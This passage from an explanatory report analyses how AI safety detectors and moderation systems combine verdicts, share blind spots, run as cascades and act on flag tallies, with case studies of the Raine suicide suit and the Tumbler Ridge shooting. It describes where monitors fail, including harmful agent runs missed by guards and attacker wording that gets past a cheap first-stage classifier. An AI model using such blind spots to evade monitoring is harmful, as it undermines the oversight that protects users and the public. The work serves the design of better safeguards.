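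*BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested detectors on complete records of what agents did, including commands, files and tool outputs. It proposes training guards on such records, each with a label for the whole run, and tests the trained guards on a difficult selection from AgentHazard. The table covers runs by an agent based on GPT-5.5. Its last column is calculated here from the paper's accuracy, recall and F1 scores, which imply 195 harmful runs and 68 harmless ones.

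| Detector | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge | 85% | 57% |
| Three guards trained on whole runs | 89% to 93% | 38% to 47% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged harmful runs no more often than harmless ones, even with access to the whole record. Reading the parts together makes detection possible, but the detector must also be able to recognise signs of harm. GPT-5.4 and the specially trained guards caught most of the harmful runs but also raised a great many false alarms. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 74%, exactly what flagging every run would have achieved. The trained guards did clearly better, at 81% to 84%.

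Those false alarms don't predict how the guards would behave on ordinary work. Every AgentHazard task has a harmful goal, so the harmless runs are presumably ones in which the agent refused or failed. Flagging an attempted attack is a different mistake from flagging a routine backup. An operator would need to test the guards on normal tasks before using them to stop an agent.

Scoring all the steps together also brings back the problem of dilution. The record of a long job may contain hundreds of harmless commands around the two that are harmful in combination, and a detector that processes the whole record can miss them, as the small language models missed harmful sentences in long lists. Scoring each step as well as the whole run would address both weaknesses, but the operator would then need a rule for combining several detectors. If a user spreads the steps over separate conversations,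 even a detector that makes no errors on single conversations will miss the connection unless the system also keeps the user's history.

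## Combining the verdicts of several detectors

A system that runs several detectors on the same text has to combine their yes-or-no verdicts into one. The simplest rules are to flag the text if any detector flags it, if all of them do, or if a majority do.

### Any, all and majority

Suppose three detectors each catch 90% of threats and wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so when one detector misjudges a message, the others are no more likely to misjudge it.

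Under the "any" rule, a threat passes only if all three detectors miss it, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. A harmless message passes only if all three clear it, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. The majority rule requires at least two detectors to flag a message. The chance of this is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% for a threat and 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% for a harmless message. The last two columns of the table apply each rule to a million messages, of which 1,000 are threats.

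| Rule | Threats caught | Harmless messages flagged | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 |
| Any | 99.9% | 14.3% | 999 | 142,482 |
| All | 72.9% | 0.01% | 729 | 125 |
| Majority | 97.2% | 0.7% | 972 | 7,243 |

The "any" and "all" rules each reduce one kind of error and increase the other, much as moving a threshold would, but the majority rule reduces both. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 that if voters are right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

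### Detectors for different harms

Voting works here because all three detectors look for the same thing. Many systems instead run separate detectors for, say, threats, fraud and encouragement of self-harm. Suppose each catches 90% of its own harm and flags 5% of everything else. When a threat arrives, the threat detector will probably flag it, but a majority needs a second flag, and the other two detectors have no reason to give one. The majority rule then catches

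0.9 × (1 − 0.95²) + 0.1 × 0.05² = 8.8%

of threats. In 81% of cases the threat detector is right and the other two outvote it. The "any" rule catches 91%.

Flagging a message if any detector flags it also matches the policy, which forbids threats, fraud and encouragement of self-harm separately. But false flags add up. With 13 categories, the number in OpenAI's moderation service, the system would flag 49% of harmless messages if each detector wrongly flagged 5% of them independently of the others. Keeping the total at 5% would require a rate of about 0.4% per category.

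Averaging the detectors' scores can do even worse than a majority vote. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) prove in *AID* that an equal-weight average can rank harmful texts no better than chance, even if each detector's score is ideal for its own harm. For example, suppose a single number x describes each text, and x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless texts, −3 for fraud and 5 for threats. The ideal fraud score is then −3x − 4.5 and the ideal threat score is 5x − 12.5. Their average is x − 8.5, which rises with x, so a typical fraud (−11.5) scores below a typical harmless text (−8.5), and the average's AUROC for fraud is about 0.02. Taking the higher of the two scores avoids the problem, because it gives 4.5 for a typical fraud, 12.5 for a typical threat and −4.5 for a typical harmless text.

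The paper's method learns to weight the detectors differently for each text, so that the most relevant one counts most. Its AUROC was 0.07 to 0.21 higher than the best individual detector's, but it needs labelled examples of the mixture of harms the operator cares about.

A majority can also overrule the one correct verdict when all the judges do the same job. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested panels of three language models on fact-checking, including claims for which the evidence conflicts. The paper broke down by vote 27 cases in which a panel wrongly declared such a claim supported or refuted. In almost half of them, one judge had correctly answered that the evidence conflicted but was outvoted. Returning "conflicting" whenever any judge did so cut the error rate from 18.7% to 10.0%. This rule will also tend to return "conflicting" more often when the evidence is clear.

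### The doctrinal paradox

Voting gets harder when a policy has several elements. Suppose a policy forbids "a threat against an identifiable target", and someone posts, "Whoever keeps parking across the ramp on Hale Street is going to regret it." Three raters consider each element.

| | Is it a threat? | Is the target identifiable? | Does it break the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | yes | yes |
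| Rater B | yes | no | no |
| Rater C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three raters find that the post is a threat, and two find that its target is identifiable. Together, these majority answers make the post a violation, yet two of the three raters find no violation. Each rater has reasoned correctly from their own answers. The conflict arises because only rater A answered yes to both questions.

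Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) credits it to Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who noticed it in courts with several judges. In their example, one judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and a third finds both. The defendant wins if the judges vote on liability and loses if they vote on the two issues separately.

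List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. When one proposition is the conjunction of two others, as here, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group answers if it accepts every combination of consistent individual answers, gives all members equal weight and applies the same rule to every question.

A moderation system therefore has to relax one of the requirements, usually the one that every question be treated alike. In a premise-based procedure, the raters vote on each element and the system deduces the verdict from those votes, while in a conclusion-based procedure the raters vote only on the verdict.

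The wording of the policy determines which procedure is stricter. When a violation requires every element, the premise-based procedure is stricter. If a policy has three elements and each of three raters finds a different one missing, all three think the post is allowed, but each element has a majority of two, so the system flags the post. The premise-based procedure is more lenient when any one element is enough. Suppose a policy forbids both threats and publishing home addresses. One rater sees only a threat, another sees only an address, and the third sees neither. Two of the three find a violation, but neither element has a majority, so the premise-based procedure allows the post.

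### Which procedure to use

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare the accuracy of the two procedures. In their model, a violation requires two elements, each equally common and independent of the other. Every rater judges each element correctly with the same probability, and all errors are independent. With three raters who are right about each element 80% of the time, the model gives these results:

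| | Votes on the elements | Votes on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 80% | 70% |
| Messages with only one element flagged | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Messages with neither element flagged | 1.1% | 0.5% |

If each element occurs in 10% of messages, then 10,000 messages include 100 violations. Voting on the elements catches 80 of them and raises 255 false flags. Voting on the verdict catches 70 and raises 161, so it makes fewer errors overall. This fits Bovens and Rabinowicz's finding that voting on the verdict can do better when voters are few, not very accurate, and asked about something that is rarely true, conditions that are common in moderation.

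Part of that advantage comes from raters reaching the right answer for the wrong reasons. If a message contains a threat but no identifiable target, a rater who overlooks the threat and imagines a target will still correctly vote "no violation". Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that the premise-based procedure is always better at reaching the right verdict without a mistake about either element. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalise the model and also favour the premise-based procedure when the group wants to be right about the reasons.

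Adding raters can make the conclusion-based procedure worse at detecting violations. A rater who is right about each of the two elements 65% of the time will recognise both in only 42% of violations. Most raters will then vote against flagging a typical violation, so a large panel would almost never flag one. This happens whenever accuracy on each element is below about 71%, the square root of one half. By contrast, voting on each element separately becomes more reliable with every pair of raters added.

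For most moderation systems, the better default is to have raters answer a question about each element and derive the verdict from those answers. The operator can then tell a user which element the post met, and the user can dispute it. Bovens and Rabinowicz regard this as an advantage of the premise-based procedure in politics too. The operator can also calculate each rater's overall verdict from the same answers, and send the post to a more experienced reviewer if the two procedures give different results. When a false flag would do serious harm, for example by closing an account automatically, it makes sense to act only if both procedures result in a violation verdict.

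### Detectors that miss the same things

All these figures assume that classifiers make independent errors, but the errors of real safety classifiers are far from independent. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that gives the probability of each answer to a fixed question, such as whether a chatbot's response is harmful. The study treated a verdict as confident if Jev gave one answer a probability of at least 93%. Less confident cases could go to a stronger judge, but the confident ones would go unchecked.

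Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that human annotators had labelled harmful. The team then tested two open guard models, setting their confidence cut-offs so that each would refer as many responses to a stronger judge as Jev did. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard missed 33. If their errors were independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would share about 3 misses (30 × 29/267), but they shared 15. Jev and WildGuard shared 16, compared with about 4 expected if their errors were independent.

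If an operator added Llama Guard 3 to Jev and checked everything that either model flagged or was unsure about, the number of unchecked misses would fall from 30 to 15, rather than to the 3 the operator might expect.

Some of these shared misses may be borderline responses that the annotators should not have labelled harmful. In a separate audit of 200 responses, Lee and colleagues' two annotators agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.21), and none of Jev's confident misses got a "harmful" label from both. The final labels, which mostly followed one designated annotator, marked as harmful ten responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both much stronger models, caught only one. It's unclear whether the models or the annotator were wrong about the other nine, but a second model added little in either case.

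To see how much shared misses matter, suppose that 6% of the threats in the three-detector example use slang that none of the detectors recognises. Each detector still misses 10% of all threats, and its misses among the remaining 94% are independent of the other detectors' misses.

| Rule | Threats caught, independent misses | Threats caught, some misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 99.9% | 94.0% |
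| Majority | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| All | 72.9% | 82.5% |

Each detector is as accurate as before, but the "any" rule now misses 60 times as many threats. The "all" rule catches more threats than before, because detectors that miss the same threats also catch the same ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of language models is worth. The nine models came from seven families, and their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli's formula for the effective number of votes is

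k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. However many similar judges were added, the total could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On another dataset the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Items on which human annotators also disagreed explained little of the shortfall. The task is unrelated to safety, but Kohli got a similar result (2.0 effective votes) when the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

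Giving more weight to the votes of accurate judges, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains why weighted voting can fall short. Weighted voting is the best possible rule when judges err independently of one another given the true answer, but shared training data, similar architectures and reused prompts all break that condition.

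An operator choosing a second detector should look at how many of the current detector's misses each candidate catches. A candidate with lower overall accuracy may be more useful if it fails on different items. Making the current detector more cautious takes more computation than adding a second one. When Lee and colleagues raised Jev's confidence cut-off to 99%, only 1.9% of harmful responses still passed unchecked, but 63% of all responses needed a stronger judge.

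### Cascades

A cascade runs its detectors one after another to save money. A cheap classifier screens all the traffic, and a stronger, more expensive model examines only what the cheap one flags. In the simplest design, the system acts only if both flag the content, so it gives the same verdicts as the "all" rule but costs less to run. The system misses any harmful content that the cheap classifier clears, even if the stronger model would have caught it.

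Suppose the strong model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. A cheap classifier in front of it forwards 98% of violations and 20% of harmless messages, and the two make independent errors. Among a million messages with 1,000 violations, the results are:

| | Violations caught | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 900 | 9,990 |
| Cascade | 882 | 1,998 |
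| Cascade, with a lower threshold for the strong model | 931 | 5,994 |

The cascade loses 18 violations but removes four-fifths of the false flags, because a harmless message is now flagged only if both classifiers flag it. The operator can then lower the strong model's threshold to catch more violations, at the expense of some additional false flags. The last row uses a threshold at which the strong model alone would catch 95% of violations and wrongly flag 3% of harmless messages. With this threshold, the cascade catches more violations and wrongly flags fewer harmless messages than the strong model did alone at its original threshold, and the strong model processes only a fifth of the traffic.

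Shared errors affect a cascade differently from the "any" rule. If the lightweight classifier misses only violations that the strong model would also have missed, the cascade misses no more than the strong model would alone. The cascade reduces false flags only when the two make different mistakes about harmless messages.

Real cascades have shown this benefit. In 2025 probe experiments, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of their largest one. In some settings the pair did slightly better than the largest classifier alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. Kramár and colleagues gave their Gemini probe two thresholds. The system passed anything below the lower one, flagged anything above the upper one, and sent the rest to a language model. When the language model handled about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or the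 language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of always using the language model. The error bars are wide, so the lower cost is better established than the lower error.

An operator can avoid losing violations at the screening stage by making the first classifier very sensitive, as OpenAI does for biology and self-harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic cascade against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The team set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the stronger model. Testers found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate as in an earlier system with a single classifier (0.0088 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.0089), and the cascade used less than a fifth as much computation. These rates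 rest on only five weaknesses in the cascade and two in the earlier system. A later version, with a probe as the first stage, flagged just 0.05% of real traffic.

A cascade gives attackers a weaker target, though, because wording that reliably gets past the lightweight first classifier never reaches the stronger model. Both Anthropic papers warn that good results on a fixed set of attacks may not last once people start looking for new ones.

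Losses at the screening stage can also be hard to notice. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured this on school mathematics problems, where they could check every answer. A small model answered each question, and a second model (GPT-4o mini) decided whether to accept the answer or replace it. The researchers also repeatedly retrained the small model on the replacements, which made it worse. The second model's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A platform that examines only escalated messages has the same problem, since it collects no evidence about the messages its screening classifier cleared.

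Stronger checking models reduced the share of wrong answers accepted on harder problems from 42% to between 5% and 9%. But one of them rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it also rejected some correct ones, which cancelled much of the saving. A more expensive model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao, 2026) found that when grading answers against a list of criteria, language models costing at least 16 times as much as Jev were mostly wrong in the same places as Jev.

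*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) proposes testing every stage on labelled data before launch. Each stage has a limit on errors among the answers it accepts, and the operator deploys the cascade only if every stage stays within its limit. For a moderation cascade, this would mean measuring how much harmful content the low-compute classifier clears, instead of judging the system by its final flags.

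### Exceptions for news, education and satire

Many policies forbid a kind of content but make exceptions for news, education or satire. A system can use two detectors, one for the forbidden content and one for the exception. The detectors measure different things, so counting their verdicts as votes makes no sense. Content breaks the policy if the first detector correctly flags it and no exception applies.

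Suppose a newspaper reports, "The man told the shopkeeper, 'I'll burn this place down with you in it.' A court jailed him for two years." The violence detector scores the text 0.92 and the news detector scores it 0.95, each with a threshold of 0.5. Both verdicts are correct. The text contains a violent threat, but it should pass because it is news. An "any" rule that treated both verdicts as flags would block it, as would a system that used only the violence detector.

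Suppose someone pastes the report into a forum and adds: "He had the right idea. She still opens up alone at six, and on Friday I'll finish what he started."

| Passage | Violence score | News score |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper report | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| The poster's own lines | 0.85 | 0.10 |

If the system takes the highest score from each detector, the post counts as violent and as news, so it passes. Every score in the table is right, but the news exception covers only the report, and the system has applied it to a new threat. The post contains violence outside the report, but a summary of the whole post doesn't show where the exception stops. The structure resembles the doctrinal paradox, in which each element had a majority but the majorities were made up of different people.

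The correct rule is to flag the post if any passage is violent and isn't covered by an exception. But scoring each passage in isolation would cause other errors. The quoted sentence about burning down the shop looks like a direct threat if a detector can't read the words around it, and "finish what he started" is much less alarming without the report. The exception detector should therefore read the whole text and decide which passages the exception covers.

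An exception detector's false positives let harmful content through and its misses block legitimate content, the reverse of other detectors. If the violence detector catches 90% of real threats and the exception detector wrongly excuses 10% of real threats, the system catches only 81%, assuming the errors are independent. That assumption is optimistic when people can disguise a threat as a joke or a news item. A high threshold for granting exceptions prevents some of these losses but blocks more genuine journalism and satire. Borderline exceptions are good candidates for human review, since whether something is satire may depend on who is writing and for whom.

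Systems without a separate exception detector rely on the main classifier to make the distinction, and it often gets it wrong. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests and tested it on harmless security questions, including requests to explain a famous data breach, check code for weaknesses, and help with a security course. The model wrongly flagged 14% of these, compared with 0.3% of ordinary prompts.

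## From correct flags to no action

Once a system flags a message, the operator must decide what to do about the sender. Most flags for a rare harm are wrong, so acting on every flag would be rash. Operators can instead count the flags for each conversation or account and act when the count reaches a threshold.

A simple rule of this kind is to act if at least k messages in the last w days scored t or more. Of these three parameters, only t applies to the classifier's score. An operator can also apply several rules to the same tally, such as showing a helpline number after one flag and sending the account to a human reviewer after five flags in a week. Under the second rule, an account can collect four correct flags every week for a year without anyone reviewing it.

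### Whose tally it is

Under its published rule for GPT-5, OpenAI warns and then cuts off customers that repeatedly reach high risk levels. It keeps one tally for a whole organisation and does not specify in the rule how many times counts as "repeatedly".

Many of these customers are companies whose own users write the requests, so one persistent user could cause thousands of others to lose access. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that companies attach a safety identifier, a fixed code for the individual user, to each request. OpenAI can then delay that user's answers while it runs extra checks, or block the user completely after a violation it is highly confident about. It can't currently undo such a block. A blocked user who opens a new account with the company may get a new code and an empty tally, and OpenAI leaves it to the company to prevent this.

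In ChatGPT itself, more of the steps depend on human judgement. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes them as follows:

| Step | What leads to it |
|---|---|
| Human review | An automated system flags an account or conversation |
| Dismissal or lower priority | The reviewer finds little risk or no violation |
| Ban, possibly covering the user's other accounts | The reviewer finds a serious enough offence |
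| In-depth investigation | The case has signs of serious real-world harm |
| Message to a parent | The system and reviewers find possible acute distress on a teenager's linked account |
| Referral to the police | The conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others |

OpenAI reasonably justifies the human step by saying that automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent. But it also estimates that 500,000 of every billion ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Reading those at two minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, so the number of reviewers limits how low the threshold for review can be.

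### How tallies catch innocent users

False flags add up over a user's messages just as they do over the segments of a long text. If errors are independent and 0.1% of harmless messages are flagged, a rule that acts after three flags still catches about 8% of users who send 1,000 harmless messages. The table gives the share of innocent users caught for other flag thresholds and numbers of messages.

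| Flags needed | 100 messages | 1,000 messages | 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 8% | 99.7% |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 0.4% | 97% |

If a user's tally of flags never resets, almost every heavy user will eventually reach three through false flags alone. Someone who sends 100 messages a week has an 89% chance of doing so within a year. Resetting the tally each week lowers that chance to 0.8%, but a user who sends one concerning message every two weeks will then never reach three flags.

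In practice, false flags cluster on certain users. Suppose 1% of users write crime fiction and get false flags on 10% of their messages, while nobody else gets any. The average rate is still 0.1%, and the three-flag rule now catches 1% of users instead of 8%, but those users have about 100 flags each. Raising the requirement from three flags to 50 would still catch practically all of them, whereas it would catch nobody if errors were independent. Counting flags can't clear these users, so somebody has to read what they wrote.

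### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), alleges detailed figures about flags, which their *First Amended Complaint* repeats.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025. OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. On the day he died, Raine uploaded a photograph related to his suicide plans, and it scored 0% for self-harm.

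The missed photograph is a separate failure from the flags that led to no action. It scored zero, so it would have passed at any usable threshold and added nothing to any tally. Fixing this requires a better detector, such as one that assesses an image together with the messages before it. An image classifier that gets only the photograph can't take account of months of conversation about suicide.

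If the 377 flags were correct, the detector worked as intended, and a more accurate one would not have stopped any conversation. The system lacked a rule for acting on the flags. Even an operator who counted only scores above 90% would have had 23 flags, far more than the three in the example above. Nor can chance errors plausibly explain the total, since at a false flag rate of 0.1%, it would take about 377,000 harmless messages to produce 377 flags.

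The weekly rise in flags is harder to interpret, because heavier use produces more flags even if the share of worrying messages stays the same. The complaint also alleges that Raine was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March. This doesn't matter for a rule that counts flags per week, since the count rises either way.

It is also unclear whose messages the system flagged. According to the complaint, the system scored every message, and Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. Some of the 377 flagged messages may therefore be ChatGPT's. These could include replies that urged him to get help, because OpenAI's moderation service can also flag refusals.

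It is also not certain that anyone at OpenAI had these scores at the time. The complaint presents them as what OpenAI's systems recorded, but it attributes the image score to the Moderation API, which any developer can use. Plaintiffs seldom have a company's internal logs when they first file a suit, so the family's lawyers may have run the chat history through the public service afterwards. If so, OpenAI could have detected what the scores flagged, but it may not have done so.

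The complaint also cites OpenAI's documentation, which gives an accuracy of up to 99.8% for detecting self-harm. That figure means little because self-harm is so rare that a program that never flags anything would be even more accurate.

### OpenAI's reply

In November 2025, OpenAI argued in court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed improper use of the chatbot, since its terms forbid seeking advice on self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and accused OpenAI of blaming Raine for using ChatGPT as it was programmed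 to work.

If the figure of more than 100 is right, the chatbot often responded to the danger in its answers, and "no action" describes only the layer above it, which could have ended the conversation or brought in a person but did neither. Ending a conversation is not obviously the best response to someone in crisis, who may then lose the only place where anything is pointing them to help. But a system that repeats the same advice 100 times is not taking into account that the earlier attempts didn't work.

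OpenAI had given a more general account of its failures in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued. It acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It also said that some content had got past its filters, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and that it was adjusting the thresholds.

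That explanation could account for the photograph, though changing the threshold would not get an image with a score of zero flagged. It doesn't explain why hundreds of flagged messages would lead to no action. The same post describes human review for users who plan to harm others, and says that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. It mentions no equivalent review for users who might harm themselves. Messages to parents, introduced later that year, were one way to fill this gap.

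The allegations remain unproven. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine suit among the cases that California's courts are handling together. By December 2026, 33 of them were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability.

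### Tumbler Ridge

In another case, the flag reached a human reviewer and led to action, but not to a call to the police. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then took her own life. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to inform the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

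The people suing OpenAI, however, say that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). British Columbia's suit alleges that OpenAI's leadership declined to do so because the case fell short of a "higher threshold", as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports. If so, an automated system and human reviewers both judged the account correctly, but neither judgement led to a referral.

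The rule was meant to prevent attacks, but it tested only for signs in a chat that an attack was imminent. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who asked in June whether violence was imminent could have correctly answered "no", and a referral might still have been worthwhile. A threat can also be credible long before the person has settled on a date.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but found the account only after her name became public. When a user gets around a ban, the operator may know less than before, because the new account starts without the old one's flags.

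OpenAI had begun to change its referral rules some months before O'Leary's letter. The new criteria allow for users who pose an imminent risk but never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. A rule that required all three would catch only one in eight dangerous users if they mentioned each one half the time, independently of the others. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

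In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). In court, OpenAI denies that it had a legal duty to do so. In November, it asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 suits, arguing among other things that it should not be held to a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a patient's threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

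According to Infobae, OpenAI also told the court that use of the account fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. As a defence, this suggests that the chats gave little warning. It also shows a weakness in counting flags, because a count of recent flags would probably have fallen along with use in the months before the attack, whereas in the Raine complaint the weekly flags rose before the death.

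The public may soon be able to judge how strong the warning signs were. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as guidance on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the largely unredacted complaints are due to become public on 8 December.

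### The case for a high threshold

The threshold for acting on a flag protects people who write about violence but never commit any. Nobody hears about these people, so after an attack it is easy to conclude that the threshold was too high.

The right threshold depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the operator knows. Let B be the harm that acting would prevent if the danger is real, and C the harm that acting would do if it isn't. Acting has the better expected result when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

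p > C / (B + C)

Showing someone a helpline number does almost no harm if they don't need it, so C is tiny and the threshold should be low. Closing an account harms an innocent user more. With a police referral, both numbers are large. Sending armed officers to the door of someone who was writing a short story can do serious and lasting damage, and so can the record of a false accusation. But a school shooting is so much worse that, if the police could reliably prevent it, the threshold for a referral would still be fairly low. If preventing an attack is worth 99 false referrals, for instance, the threshold is 1%.

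B depends heavily on how often the police would prevent an attack referred to them. British Columbia's lawsuit asserts that one telephone call could have prevented the tragedy, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Perhaps it could, but the police can't hold someone for months over a conversation. If they would prevent only one in ten of the attacks referred to them, B shrinks by a factor of ten.

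The base rate is the bigger difficulty. Imagine a service with 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack, and two possible rules for telling the police:

| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planners referred | 80% | 40% |
| Other users referred | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Correct referrals | 400 | 200 |
| False referrals | 50,000 | 500 |

The loose rule finds 200 more planners but also refers 49,500 more innocent people to the police, or about 250 for each additional planner. The police would also have to find the 400 real cases among more than 50,000 people, and might well start disregarding such referrals.

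These figures leave out the harm from lost privacy. Some people tell a chatbot thoughts they have told nobody else. If they expect a remark about violence or suicide to lead to a police visit, some will stop making such remarks, and then neither the chatbot nor the classifier can respond. This argument is stronger in self-harm cases, where the person who may lose trust is also the person at risk, than in cases where other people may die.

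None of this shows that OpenAI's old threshold was right. O'Leary's letter doesn't include error rates for referrals or the number of other accounts that would meet the new criteria. How much harm the new rule could do depends on that number. The Tumbler Ridge account is known because an attack followed, and there may have been many similar accounts whose owners attacked no one. The formula does support a wider range of responses between a ban and a police referral. Mistakes do less harm with OpenAI's messages to parents, and with the trusted contacts it planned in April 2026 for adult users, than with a referral, so both can reasonably have a lower threshold.

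### Carrying context between conversations

A tally counts flags without recording what the messages contained. Two users with five flags each look the same, even if one was quoting song lyrics and the other was writing farewell letters. A tally also can't capture a conversation that is worrying only in light of an earlier one.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system meant to deal with this problem. In this system, a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier conversations that suggest a serious risk. ChatGPT can use the notes in later conversations to decide whether to calm the situation, withhold details or direct the user to help. The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are for rare, high-risk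 situations and separate from ChatGPT's general memory.

OpenAI tested how often the model gave the intended safe response in conversations that imitated high-risk situations. The first row below shows the effect of the wider update, including new training, within one long conversation. The second gives results for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, when risks were spread over several conversations.

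| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

These are substantial gains, but OpenAI doesn't give the rates they started from. If "improved by 50%" is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves a 70% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. OpenAI also chose difficult test conversations, so the results don't show how often the system will help in ordinary use.

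The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is more worrying because a wrong note can affect every conversation until it expires, while a wrong flag affects only one message. For example, if the system mistakes a novelist's character for the novelist, the resulting note could make ChatGPT guarded about the whole book. In tests on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. That is reassuring about the average user, but people with a mistaken note would be too rare to affect such a comparison. OpenAI doesn't report how often the system writes a note about someone who is not at risk.

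The system also changes only ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's description doesn't connect the notes to human review, parents or the police, so the notes would not have changed the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account. A user who opens a second account would presumably start without notes, just as they would start with an empty tally.

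## Weighted sums, where a good score offsets a bad one

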